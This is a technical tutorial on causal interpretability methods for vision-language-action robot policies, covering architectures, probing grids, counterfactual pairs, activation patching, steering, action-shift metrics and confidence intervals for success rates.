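# Causal tests of vision-language-action models: probing, counterfactual pairs, activation patching and steering

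## Robot policies built on vision-language models, and the order of the tests

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Most VLAs start from a vision-language model, a network trained on web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Engineers then train this model on recorded robot demonstrations to output movements. RT-2 introduced the approach in 2023. Later examples include OpenVLA, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, and Nvidia's GR00T series. Roboticists call any mapping from observations to movements a policy, and they call the pretrained part of a VLA its backbone.

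A vision-language-action model can succeed at a task for reasons that its success rate does not reveal. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a policy that puts a can of soup into a basket on command, but misses when the basket is five centimetres further left. Watching the successful attempts would not have shown whether the policy located the basket or repeated a movement from its training. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, can test this more directly. Researchers record the network's internal signals, change some of them, and measure whether the robot's movement changes. Most of these methods come from work on language models, and some are no longer meaningful when applied to robots.

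### From an instruction to an action chunk

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) gives the example of a table with an apple on the left and a banana on the right. The policy receives one image from a fixed camera, one from a camera on the robot's wrist, the text "pick up the apple", and the robot's state, which is a list of numbers such as joint angles and gripper position.

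The network first turns this input into tokens, the units it processes. An image encoder cuts each picture into small square patches and converts each patch into a vector. With 224 × 224 pixel pictures and 14 × 14 pixel patches, one camera yields 16 × 16 = 256 tokens and two cameras yield 512. The instruction adds four or five. Depending on the model, the state either joins these tokens or goes straight to the part that generates actions.

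A stack of transformer layers then processes all the tokens together. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. An activation is any intermediate value in this computation, such as the residual stream at the word "apple" at layer 12. Inside a layer, a multilayer perceptron works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Attention compares a "query" vector at the receiving position with a "key" vector at every position it may read from, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the "value" vectors of those positions and adds the result to the receiving position's residual stream. The position of the word "apple" can therefore receive information from the image patches that show the apple.

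The attention mask, a fixed rule about which positions can attend to which, determines whether information can also flow the other way, from the word to the patches. In π0.5, images and instruction can attend to each other. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, two other VLAs that *Causal Analysis* covers, image positions cannot attend to the instruction that follows them. Changing "apple" to "banana" while keeping the same pictures therefore leaves every image activation in those two models unchanged, so copying image activations between the two runs cannot have any effect. Because the mask guarantees this null result, it is not evidence about what the policy has learned.

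The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. In Grant and colleagues' setup of π0.5, the chunk occupies 50 token positions, or 350 numbers for an arm with seven action components (six for the hand's motion and one for the gripper). The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then the policy runs again on new camera images. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. A researcher can examine the predicted chunk without executing it (an open-loop test) or let the actions change what the cameras record next (a closed-loop test).

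π0.5 can insert a step before the movement. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, had the model first write a subtask, such as "pick up the plate" for the request "put away the dishes", and then generate the chunk from the observation and the subtask. In this mode the original request reaches the arm only through the generated text. Anyone who alters the request therefore needs to record that text as well, or a change in planning will look like a change in motor control.

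Many of the experiments run on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 household-style manipulation tasks. Its four suites test knowledge of goals, objects, spatial relations and longer sequences. LIBERO supplies the two camera views, state and instruction described above. It is convenient because a simulator can restore a scene exactly and count successes automatically. It is less suited to questions about language because its instructions are short and follow templates. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) also cautions that LIBERO's constrained scenes may let a policy infer the task from the picture. A policy that ignores the instruction on LIBERO might still need it in a real kitchen.

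### Three ways of producing actions

The oldest method treats movement as text. OpenVLA divides the range of each action component into 256 bins and gives each bin a token. With a range from −1 to 1, each bin is 2/256, or about 0.008, wide, and a sideways motion of 0.30 falls into the 167th bin. The model produces one token per component, so a seven-component action takes seven tokens in succession. It still has all the usual outputs of a language model, including a score for each possible token. But because it must choose among bins, a small internal disturbance can make it choose the wrong one. The workshop version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* examines the consequences of this scheme for interpretability.

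OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant, predicts continuous action values directly instead of choosing among bins. Training minimises the absolute difference between each predicted value and the demonstrated one. The reported success rate on LIBERO is 97.1 per cent. A small disturbance now shifts the output slightly instead of switching it to another bin, so the effect of an intervention is easier to measure. However, the model no longer scores each alternative, and it returns only one chunk of actions per observation, even when several different reaches would work.

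Flow matching, the method of π0.5 and GR00T, starts from random noise and moves it towards an action chunk in several small steps. A separate network, the action expert, computes the steps. During training the expert receives a blend of noise x₀ and a demonstrated chunk x₁,

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁,

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The expert learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from the blend, the value of t and the backbone's output, and the training loss is the squared error of that prediction. Take a single component with demonstrated value 0.6 and noise −0.4. Halfway along, the blend is 0.1, and the correct velocity is 1.0. At run time no demonstration exists, so the policy draws fresh noise and repeatedly adds a fraction of the predicted velocity. With ten steps and a constant velocity of 1.0, the component would climb from −0.4 through −0.3 and −0.2 up to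 0.6. In practice the expert predicts a new velocity at each step. Different noise can lead to different chunks for the same observation, which lets the policy represent several valid ways of reaching the apple.

These categories describe how a finished policy acts, and training may mix them. π0.5 first learns from discrete action tokens, then gains its action expert in a second stage. An untrained expert can damage what the backbone has already learned, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). One remedy, knowledge insulation, stops the expert's training signal from reaching the backbone while the backbone learns from discrete action tokens. Two policies with the same architecture can therefore have backbones that learned about action differently, and a result for one checkpoint need not hold for another.

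### How the action expert reads the backbone

In π0.5 the expert runs alongside the backbone, layer by layer. Wulff and Cangelosi report that the image encoder has 400 million parameters, the language model 2.6 billion, and the expert 300 million. The action tokens have their own weights but share each layer's attention operation with the image and text tokens, an arrangement called joint attention. An action token at layer 5, for example, can attend to the keys and values that the backbone computed at that layer.

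GR00T N1.7 separates the two networks more sharply. Its backbone first encodes the observation into a set of vectors. The expert's 32 layers then alternate between cross-attention, where action tokens attend to those vectors, and self-attention, where they attend to each other. A mask makes the instruction's tokens available only at every fourth layer, so language can enter directly at eight layers.

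This wiring determines how a change to the backbone can affect the robot's actions. A change at layer 5 of π0.5's backbone can reach the action tokens at that layer and through the backbone's later layers. In GR00T N1.7, a similar change can affect the actions only through the backbone's output vectors. A curve of effect against layer therefore means something different in each model, even when the two curves look alike.

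In π0.5, a mask prevents image and text tokens from attending to action tokens, so no information flows from the expert back to the backbone. The backbone's keys and values therefore stay fixed while the expert refines the action chunk, and *Shallow-π* (2026), a study of smaller flow-matching policies, notes that the policy can store them once and reuse them at every step. Each chunk takes one pass through the backbone and several through the expert.

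### Where methods for language models stop fitting

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, an ICML workshop paper, Goyal (2026) argues that existing interpretability tools depend on properties that text transformers happen to have. These include one residual stream, one output vocabulary, layers of a single kind, one forward pass per output and a target token that a researcher can verify. Goyal lists seven such properties, labels the corresponding cautions A1 to A7, and sorts VLAs into seven architecture types, each of which lacks between two and six of these properties. The danger is that when an assumption fails, the tool still runs and returns numbers that look reasonable.

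A VLA with an action expert has two residual streams instead of one, usually of different widths. *DiMaS* (2026), which proposes a steering method, indexes the expert's activations by layer, token position and denoising step, while the backbone's need only layer and position. So a reference to "layer 12" also needs to specify the stream and, for the expert, the denoising step. A direction found in the backbone cannot simply be added to the expert's activations, because the vectors may have different numbers of dimensions.

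The output vocabulary matters to any method that translates activations into words. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes one such method, the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix (the table that converts the last layer's vector into token scores) to an earlier layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) uses a related projection to label neurons with words. OpenVLA has such a matrix for its actions. π0.5 has one for text, but its action expert ends in a linear map to continuous values. Even if the dimensions allowed an activation from the action expert to be multiplied by the text matrix, the resulting ranked list of words would have no established relation to the movement.

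A language model makes one pass for each token, whereas flow matching takes several denoising steps to produce each chunk of actions. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to intervene at the first step, the last or all of them, and these are different experiments. Two runs with identical inputs also produce different chunks if they start from different noise, so part of the measured effect is chance unless both runs start from the same noise.

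The lack of a single correct output is harder to fix. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a researcher can check that an intervention lowers the score of "Paris" and raises that of "Rome". But there is no single correct chunk of 350 numbers for picking up an apple. The recorded demonstration shows one acceptable reach, and a policy that departs from it may still grasp the apple. Wulff and Cangelosi compare their altered runs with the original demonstration, so they claim only that such a comparison can show that the instruction influences the action, not that the policy interprets the instruction correctly.

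OpenVLA is the closest to a language model on all these points, so a method that works on it has passed only the easiest test. The layer assumption fails most visibly in GR00T N1.7, where a regular rise and fall across layers may reflect the alternating attention types rather than the task.

### Presence, use and control

If a small classifier can tell from the activations at layer 10 whether the instruction named the apple or the banana, the information is present there. But the policy may still choose its target from the picture alone, in which case the signal has no influence on the arm. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review of methods, notes that high probe accuracy is a correlation and that a model can encode information without using it. Grant and colleagues could read the instruction from the activations of every VLA they tested, but most of those policies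 relied on it less than on vision when the scene already revealed the goal.

To show that a policy uses a signal, a researcher has to change the signal and observe the action. If activations from a "banana" run are placed into an "apple" run and the arm goes to the banana, the policy's output depends on what those activations carry. *Causal Analysis* notes that such a transfer shows where information can act, but not that it exists nowhere else. A null result is even weaker evidence, because a second copy of the information at other positions may be enough to send the arm to the apple.

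Control is the claim that an edit reliably produces an intended change, such as a slower approach or a different target, while the robot goes on functioning. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to observe a feature from the ability to control it. Showing that a policy depends on a signal doesn't establish control either, because it may be impossible to edit that signal without disturbing the robot's grip. Nor does successful control show that the policy normally uses the edited direction. A large enough push along a direction may slow the arm even if the policy never varies its speed along that direction in ordinary operation. A successful steering experiment is therefore good evidence about the edit but only indirect evidence about the unedited policy.

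### The order of the tests

The methods below are in rough order of increasing effort, starting with those that find candidates and ending with those that test them. A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ only in the factor under test. The donor run supplies activations to the recipient run.

| Method | Claim it can support | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing actions on changed inputs | The output responds to the change | Repeated runs on the same input, to measure variation from noise alone |
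| Probe grid: small classifiers for each layer and token group | The information is present | New scenes or episodes for scoring, and probes trained on shuffled labels |
| Attention maps | One position reads from another | Attention knockout, which blocks the route and measures the action |
| Counterfactual pairs | The output depends on one named factor | Identical noise and state, and correct behaviour on both inputs before any edit |
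| Attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate | Certain places are worth testing | Activation patching on a sample of high- and low-scoring places |
| Activation patching from donor to recipient | The policy's action depends on the signal at that place | The same noise, and a donor that should leave the action unchanged |
| Activation injection: patching at every timestep | The signal can govern a whole rollout | Injection from a run of the same task, and injection of random vectors |
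| Steering along a direction or learned feature | An edit controls the behaviour | Random edits of equal size, and task success as well as the intended change |

Running the tests in this order saves work because some need much more computation than others. Researchers can record activations once and train every probe on the same recording, but activation patching needs a new forward pass for each place it tests. In *Causal Analysis*, each cell of the backbone results covers one layer and one token group under one comparison, and is the average of 416 interventions (26 pairs, in both directions, with eight noise draws each). A grid of 18 layers and five token groups therefore takes 37,440 interventions for one comparison and 112,320 for three. If earlier tests narrow the 90 cells to 20, the three comparisons take 24,960. Rollouts need still more computation because each one runs the policy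 many times, and they also require a simulator or a robot.

Discarding cells risks losing some that matter, because a linear probe can miss information that the policy decodes nonlinearly, and a gradient estimate can be wrong. Wulff and Cangelosi found that attribution patching, which relies on such an estimate, agreed closely with activation patching in GR00T N1.7 but hardly at all in π0.5. It is prudent to patch a few of the rejected cells too. If they matter, the shortlist was poor and the full grid is worth running.

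Several steps are optional. Comparing a policy's actions on counterfactual pairs is enough for someone who only wants to know whether it responds to the instruction. Exhaustive activation patching may be feasible on a small model, in which case attribution patching adds little. Attention maps can be skipped whenever a patching experiment will test the same route directly. An engineer who needs a slower arm can start with steering, as long as any resulting claim is about the edit and not about how the policy normally computes its actions. If the policy acts the same on both inputs of a pair, there is no difference in behaviour for patching to explain, and the sensible next step is to find a better pair.

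To show that a policy uses a piece of information, researchers need a counterfactual pair that isolates that factor and an intervention on the activations, even if they already have an accurate probe and a suggestive attention map.

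## Measuring what an intervention does to the robot's actions

Researchers measure an intervention's effect by comparing the robot's behaviour with and without the edit. Part of the difference may come from chance or from a mismatch in the set-up, but a few decisions made before the first run keep that part small. The choice of measure determines which changes researchers can detect.

### What to fix before intervening

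The behaviour under test should be narrow enough to score, such as which of two objects the hand approaches, rather than whether the policy understands the instruction. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* limits its predictions to two possible target locations, and notes that predicting the path, grasp or speed would require additional variables.

With a flow-matching policy, the edited and unedited runs should also share their generation noise. *Boltz-Flow* (2026) reports that the same policy, given the same observation, produces action chunks whose errors vary substantially with the noise sample. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) shows a single scenario in which some noise vectors lead to a successful rollout and others to a failed one. Researchers should repeat the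 pair with other draws, since relying on one is risky. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) improves policies just by replacing freshly sampled noise with one constant vector.

Matching matters even more when the donor's activations replace the action expert's own at every denoising step. If the donor's activations fix the predicted velocities, the recipient adds the donor's movement to its own noise and ends at

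recipient's chunk = donor's chunk + (recipient's noise − donor's noise).

Suppose one component of the donor's noise is −0.4 and the velocities add 1.0, so that component of the action is 0.6. With the same velocities, a recipient that starts from 0.3 ends at 1.3. In a simulated test by Grant and colleagues, a recipient given the donor's noise reproduced the donor's action exactly. Two fresh noise draws gave errors of 2.18 and 3.73, both larger than the action vector's length of 1.03. Grant and colleagues matched the noise on their physical arm but not in their main simulated experiments.

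The initial state can matter just as much. On one LIBERO task, Grant and colleagues' π0.5 policy failed all 25 attempts in one range of consecutive seeds, but succeeded in 23 and 20 out of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. Comparing edited runs on the first range with unedited runs on the next would show a large difference that the edit did not cause. Edited and unedited runs should therefore start from the same list of states. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), a robustness study, also repeats all 8,400 rollouts for the three policies that sample their actions, using a new random seed but the same initial states, which shows how much of the result depends on sampling.

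Researchers should also choose the layers and token positions before seeing the results, or choose them on part of the data and confirm them on the rest. The largest of 90 measured effects is probably an overestimate, because effects inflated by chance are more likely to come out largest.

A hook (code that reads or replaces an activation) can also fail to affect the policy, because some VLAs bypass the standard layer function where the hook is attached. Writing the original activations back should leave the actions unchanged, but they also stay unchanged if the hook is disconnected. Writing in zeros as well can expose this fault, because the actions should then change. When Grant and colleagues tested ACT, a small policy without language input, injecting activations did not change a single bit of the action array. They conclude that ACT cannot provide evidence about transfer between tasks.

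The smallest difference that matters should determine the number of episodes. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the uncertainty of a success rate near 50 per cent at about ±30 percentage points with 10 episodes and ±10 with 100.

### Displacement towards a reference

The normalized trajectory shift, E, measures how far a patch moves the hand towards a chosen reference. *Causal Analysis* first converts the predicted commands into hand positions with forward kinematics, the geometry of the arm, and stacks the positions into one vector τ per run. Then

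E = (τ_patch − τ_orig) · (τ_ref − τ_orig) / ‖τ_ref − τ_orig‖².

The reference run has the recipient's scene but an instruction for the other object. E is 0 if the patch produces no movement in the direction from the original run to the reference run, and 1 if it covers the full distance. Suppose the hand is 20 cm to the right of its original position in the reference run, and 15 cm right and 5 cm up in the patched run. The dot product of these two shifts is 15 × 20 + 5 × 0 = 300, with the upward movement contributing nothing. Dividing by the squared length of the reference shift, 400, gives an E of 0.75.

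Root-mean-square (RMS) displacement does include it. It is the square root of the average squared distance between the patched and original hand positions, in centimetres or millimetres. For the single position in this example, it is √(15² + 5²) = 15.8 cm. Other outcomes of the same patch would score as follows.

| Patched hand relative to the original run | E | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm right, 5 cm up | 0.75 | 15.8 cm |
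| 20 cm right | 1 | 20 cm |
| 20 cm right, 20 cm up | 1 | 28.3 cm |
| 20 cm up | 0 | 20 cm |
| 20 cm left | −1 | 20 cm |

Displacement and E are both needed, because displacement doesn't distinguish a successful redirection from a push in the wrong direction, and E doesn't distinguish a clean reach from one that ends 20 cm too high. Averaging E loses more information, because patches with E = 1 and E = −1 average to zero. *Causal Analysis* reports both measures, and its main peaks are at the same layers with each.

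E is also unstable when the reference barely differs from the original, so such pairs are better left out. If the two targets are 2 cm apart, for example, a stray 2 cm drift in the right direction counts as complete transfer.

### Following the donor or the recipient

Over a whole rollout, the patched run may have no single reference path, so Grant and colleagues compare its actions with those of the donor and the recipient step by step. Their basic measure is action cosine similarity,

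cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposites. It ignores size, so a movement four times too large still scores 1. A robot executes the actual values, and on Grant and colleagues' physical arm the noise mismatch described above caused gripper commands that were too large. The cosine also combines all seven action components. If the gripper command is 1 in both actions while the hand moves by 0.3 to the left in one and 0.3 to the right in the other, the cosine is still 0.83.

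The override rate is the share of steps at which the patched action is closer to the donor's action than to the recipient's. For each step,

Δ = cos(patched, donor) − cos(patched, recipient).

Grant and colleagues treat a step as a near-tie if Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and they exclude those steps from their main override rate. If 60 of 100 steps are near-ties and 30 of the other 40 follow the donor, the main override rate is 30/40, or 75 per cent. If 20 of the near-ties also lean towards the donor, the tie-inclusive rate is (30 + 20)/100, or 50 per cent.

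Near-ties make up 0.3 per cent of steps for π0.5 but 60 per cent for X-VLA, another flow-matching policy. The figure for X-VLA falls to 32.7 per cent when the comparison uses hand velocity instead of the full action vector. X-VLA's override rate is 99.8 per cent when near-ties are excluded. When they are included, it is 52.8 per cent by hand velocity and 39.5 per cent by action cosine. Rates can therefore be compared between models only if the metric and the treatment of ties are the same.

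Grant and colleagues injected random vectors of matched size in 50 episodes. The resulting actions had an average cosine near zero with both tasks, and the tie-inclusive rate was 50 per cent, as expected by chance. A tie-inclusive rate of 50 per cent therefore does not mean that the donor has half the control.

These rates are calculated step by step, so a run can follow the donor's directions for a while and still end up elsewhere. Dynamic time warping instead compares whole paths, aligning them first so that differences in speed don't count as differences in shape. By this measure, only 45.8 per cent of π0.5's injected episodes on LIBERO's long tasks were closer to the donor, against 95.8 per cent by cosine. Grant and colleagues attribute the gap to rollouts that ended early, which makes a path look closer to the shorter of the two comparison paths. With only 24 episodes, reporting both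 figures is prudent.

### Loss against a demonstration, and task success

Wulff and Cangelosi use the flow-matching training loss as their outcome measure. For noise x₀, a recorded chunk x₁ and a predicted velocity v, it is

L = ‖v − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

If the correct velocity is 1.0, a prediction of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.09. A patch that changes the prediction to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.01, so its effect is −0.08. This measure takes little compute because it needs one velocity prediction instead of the full denoising process. It also provides the gradient that attribution patching requires. Wulff and Cangelosi could apply it to 10,000 recorded steps without a simulator.

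The loss is measured against a demonstration, so it rises even when the policy chooses a different but equally good action. The problem is worse when the edit changes the meaning of the instruction, as when Wulff and Cangelosi change "left" to "right". A policy that follows the new instruction departs from the old demonstration, and its loss rises just as it would if the edit had disrupted the policy. A demonstration of the new task would be a better target. The loss also measures error at one stage of denoising, so it doesn't show where the robot's hand would end up.

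Task success is the measure closest to what a robot's user cares about. The simulator or an observer records whether each episode succeeded, and the effect of an edit is the change in the success rate. That rate depends on how success is defined. In *Causal Analysis*, the unmodified MolmoBot policy succeeds in 57.4 per cent of pick-and-place episodes if reaching the goal state at any moment counts, but in 49.6 per cent if the object must be in the goal state at the end.

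The success rate is little help in explaining why a run failed. Grant and colleagues' random vectors reduced it to zero without making the arm perform the donor's task. Failure on the recipient's task is therefore evidence of transfer only if the arm also moves towards the donor's target.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test needs one predicted chunk for each condition, while a closed-loop rollout of 300 steps, with ten actions executed from each chunk, needs 30. Open-loop tests also make comparisons cleaner. *Causal Analysis* patches only at the first timestep, when both objects are visible and the robot is in the same state in every run. Patching only then may miss computation that matters only during the grasp.

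Small open-loop errors can grow large in closed loop, because each action changes the next observation. *When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a fine-tuned policy with centimetre-level error on recorded frames. In simulation, its errors compounded until the motion planner rejected a target as unreachable, and every episode ended within 23 steps. The policy had learned from movements of up to half a metre per step, so this is an unusually harsh case.

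*Let It Be Simple* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, between a full policy and one that received no information about the arm's state. The policy without state tracked recorded LIBERO demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy, with 0.93 to 1.03 times its error, but failed in closed loop. When restarted from exact snapshots of those failed runs, the full policy rescued 94.4 per cent of them from just before the grasp and 91.7 per cent from the grasp itself, while the policy without state rescued 5.6 per cent. An open-loop test alone would have suggested that the state input was unnecessary.

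Feedback can also correct an error. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) finds that whether a small action error grows or decays depends partly on the current state. A one-centimetre shift caused by a patch may therefore die out in free space but change the outcome near an object.

Grasping is sensitive to small errors because it has a threshold. A gripper that opens to 8 cm has 1 cm of clearance on each side of a 6 cm object, so an error of 0.9 cm makes no difference to success but an error of 1.1 cm causes a collision. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of hardware faults, motion errors of 2 cm reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 96 to 47 per cent. A patch with a small E can therefore change the outcome of a task, while one with a large E may not change it if the policy has time to recover.

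### Intervals for success rates

A success rate needs an interval, and the usual textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails with few runs. After 10 successes in 10 attempts it gives 100 per cent with no uncertainty at all. The Wilson interval avoids this. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives its endpoints as

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Ten out of ten now gives 72 to 100 per cent, and seven out of ten gives 40 to 89. *HAF-VLA* (2026) reports such intervals for ten real-robot rollouts per task, where a single success gives 2 to 40 per cent. A Bayesian alternative, used in *Memory Without Curation* (2026), starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After s successes in n runs, the distribution of plausible rates is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1).

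Both methods assume independent runs. In one of Grant and colleagues' experiments, 35 episodes came from seven task pairs, and the episodes within a pair shared a donor recording. Treating them as 35 independent results makes the interval too narrow. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* accounts for this by resampling whole tasks, with all their episodes, 4,000 times and taking the interval from the spread of the results. *Causal Analysis* also resamples by object pair for its patching curves, because eight noise draws for the same apple and banana still cover only one pair of objects.

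The absence of a significant difference is a weak result when the interval is wide. *Causal Analysis* compares the original π0.5, which succeeded in 64 of 100 real-robot trials, with a version whose action expert reads only three backbone layers, which succeeded in 67. The Wilson intervals are 54 to 73 per cent and 57 to 75. The interval that matters is the one for the difference:

3 ± 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36/100 + 0.67 × 0.33/100) × 100 = 3 ± 13 percentage points.

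The restricted policy could be anywhere from 10 points worse to 16 points better. To claim equivalence, a researcher has to state the largest acceptable difference in advance, say 5 points, and show that the whole interval lies within that margin. With success rates around 65 per cent, this would take about 700 trials per policy even if the observed difference were zero.

The paper's simulation result for MolmoBot is much stronger. Over 3,000 episodes per policy, the original averaged 46.9 per cent success and a three-layer version 46.7 per cent, each ±1.7 points. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference is −0.2 ± 2.4 points, which is within a 5-point margin but not a 2-point one. Success fell from 62.0 to 57.7 per cent on simple picking and rose slightly on the other two benchmarks, so the evidence supports similar average performance but not equivalence on each task.

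## Probing every layer and token position

A probe grid is a set of small models, one for each layer and group of tokens, trained to predict a quantity such as an object's position from the activations. Fitting these models takes little computation, and most of the work is ruling out other reasons a probe might score well.

### Labels, formulas and scores

Every timestep needs a label. A simulator can supply object positions, the gripper's opening and relations such as "the bowl is on the plate". On a real robot, someone has to measure or annotate them. Task progress avoids this. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, define it as the share of time remaining in a successful episode,

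τ = 1 − t/T,

where t is the current step and T the episode's length. Step 30 of a 120-step episode gets the label 0.75. The label is free, but it equates time with accomplishment, so it keeps falling even while the robot hesitates above the mug.

The researcher runs the policy on recorded episodes and saves each activation vector h with the label y from the same timestep. A linear probe predicts ŷ = w·h + b. For a continuous quantity, ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

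Σ(y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights. π0.5's backbone has 2,048 numbers at each token position, and a linear probe with that many weights can usually fit 1,500 training frames exactly, even if the labels are random. The penalty limits this overfitting, and the researcher chooses its strength λ using validation episodes separate from the test episodes.

For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl, logistic regression predicts a probability,

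p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and minimises the sum of −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p), usually with the same penalty.

The usual score for a continuous quantity is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the label, ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average label. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse. If a mug is at 0, 10 and 20 cm in three test episodes and the probe predicts 2, 10 and 18, R² is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. If the mug is at 8, 10 and 12 cm and the probe always predicts 10, the squared error is still 8, but R² is 1 − 8/8 = 0. Because R² depends on how much the object's position varies across the test set, a position probe's error should also be reported in centimetres.

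### Pooling over tokens

One camera yields 256 vectors at each layer, but a probe takes a single vector, so most studies average them (mean pooling). The result depends heavily on which tokens are averaged. Averaging 512 image tokens with four instruction tokens shrinks a change in one word's vector to 1/516 of its size, so a probe on that average will mostly pick up image information. Averaging only the instruction tokens shrinks the change to a quarter of its size.

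Averaging also obscures where in the image the information was. Joining the 256 patch vectors end to end would preserve the location, but the probe would then have 524,288 inputs, far too many to fit with a few hundred episodes. Separate averages for each camera, the instruction and the action tokens are a reasonable compromise. A researcher who needs finer detail can probe a single position, such as the last word of the instruction or a patch that shows the object.

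In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, the attention mask prevents image tokens from attending to the text. Probing these tokens is a useful control, because any probe that predicts the instruction from them must be using information about the scene.

### The size of the grid

Information may be available only during part of a task, so a grid can also have a separate probe for each phase. A probe trained on whole episodes can predict the gripper's opening by recognising the phase, because the gripper is closed whenever the robot carries something. Training a separate probe for each phase removes this shortcut.

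Probing every combination of 18 layers, four token groups and five phases (approach, grasp, lift, carry and release) takes 18 × 4 × 5 = 360 probes. If the information were absent everywhere and each probe had a 5 per cent chance of passing its test, about 18 would pass. Neighbouring layers share much of the residual stream, so these false positives can cluster and look like a meaningful band of layers.

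The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of cells, which gives 0.00014. A permutation test refits the probe to shuffled labels and counts how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. With N shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so reaching 0.00014 takes at least 7,199 shuffles per cell. Refitting the whole grid after each shuffle and recording only the highest of the 360 scores needs less computation. A real score above 95 per cent of those maxima is significant at the 5 per cent level, corrected for all 360 cells. With 200 shuffles, this takes 72,000 small fits.

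Shuffling individual frames makes the test too easy, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and real labels change smoothly. For the same reason, a random split of frames would give almost every test frame a near-duplicate in the training set. Each episode should therefore go entirely into either the training set or the test set, and the amount of evidence should be judged by the number of episodes rather than frames.

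### Symbolic states and the fixed-layout problem

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, tested OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks in which the robot puts a black bowl on a plate. They described each moment with 224 yes-or-no statements about objects ("bowl 1 is on plate 1") and 12 about the action ("the robot has grasped bowl 1"). They probed OpenVLA's language model at 33 places, the initial embeddings and each of the 32 transformer layers. At each place, they fitted one probe for the object statements and one for the action statements, 66 in total. They used 50 successful episodes and held out whole episodes for testing.

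Accuracy exceeded 0.90 at most layers. Lu and colleagues did not find the pattern they had expected, in which object states are readable in earlier layers and action states in later ones.

An accuracy of 0.90 is hard to interpret without knowing how often each statement is true. Lu and colleagues removed statements that were true in fewer than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the training frames. A statement that is true in 95 per cent of frames passes this filter, and a probe that always predicts "true" for it has an accuracy of 0.95. The probe's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on frames where the statement is true and on frames where it is false, would be (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

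The layout is also a difficulty because, apart from the two black bowls, every object starts in the same place in all ten tasks, and the destination is always the plate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the classification easier and may have hidden differences between layers.

A fixed layout can also let a probe read the task's identity instead of the object's position. Suppose a bowl starts in a different place in each of ten tasks, with about 1 cm of random variation within each task and a standard deviation of 8 cm between the ten places. A probe could identify the task, perhaps from the word "ramekin" in the instruction, and predict that task's average position. It would explain 8² = 64 of a total variance of 8² + 1² = 65, for an R² of 0.985, without locating the bowl. Testing on new episodes of the same ten tasks would not reveal the problem.

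One check is to subtract each task's average position from the labels and predictions before scoring, which brings this probe's R² down to 0. A stricter check is to train the probe on some layouts and test it on others, so that the bowl appears in positions absent from the training data.

A control task trains the probe on meaningless labels, in this case an arbitrary number assigned to each layout. If the probe predicts these numbers well on new episodes, it can succeed by recognising the layout alone, so a high score for position is not evidence that it reads position. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead shuffle the progress labels across all frames. Even probes with up to 1,024 hidden units did much better on the real labels. This is evidence against memorisation, but it can't rule out a layout shortcut, because shuffling frame by frame also breaks the link between label and layout.

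In these experiments, probe scores depended heavily on how the data was split between training and testing. On VLABench, a simulated benchmark with ten manipulation tasks, a progress probe reached an R² of 0.95 on episodes like those in its training set. In a separate experiment that held out whole tasks, probes trained on three tasks averaged an R² of about 0.37 on the other seven. With eight training tasks, the best combination reached about 0.85, but other combinations scored below zero.

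### Changing the input under a trained probe

A probe can predict accurately on new episodes and still rely on the wrong cue. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts the height of whichever object the instruction names. If the training instructions always name the red mug, the probe can learn to predict the mug's height regardless of the instruction. They call success on ordinary held-out data weak decodability. Strong decodability requires the same probe, without retraining, to predict correctly after a change to the input that should change the quantity being predicted.

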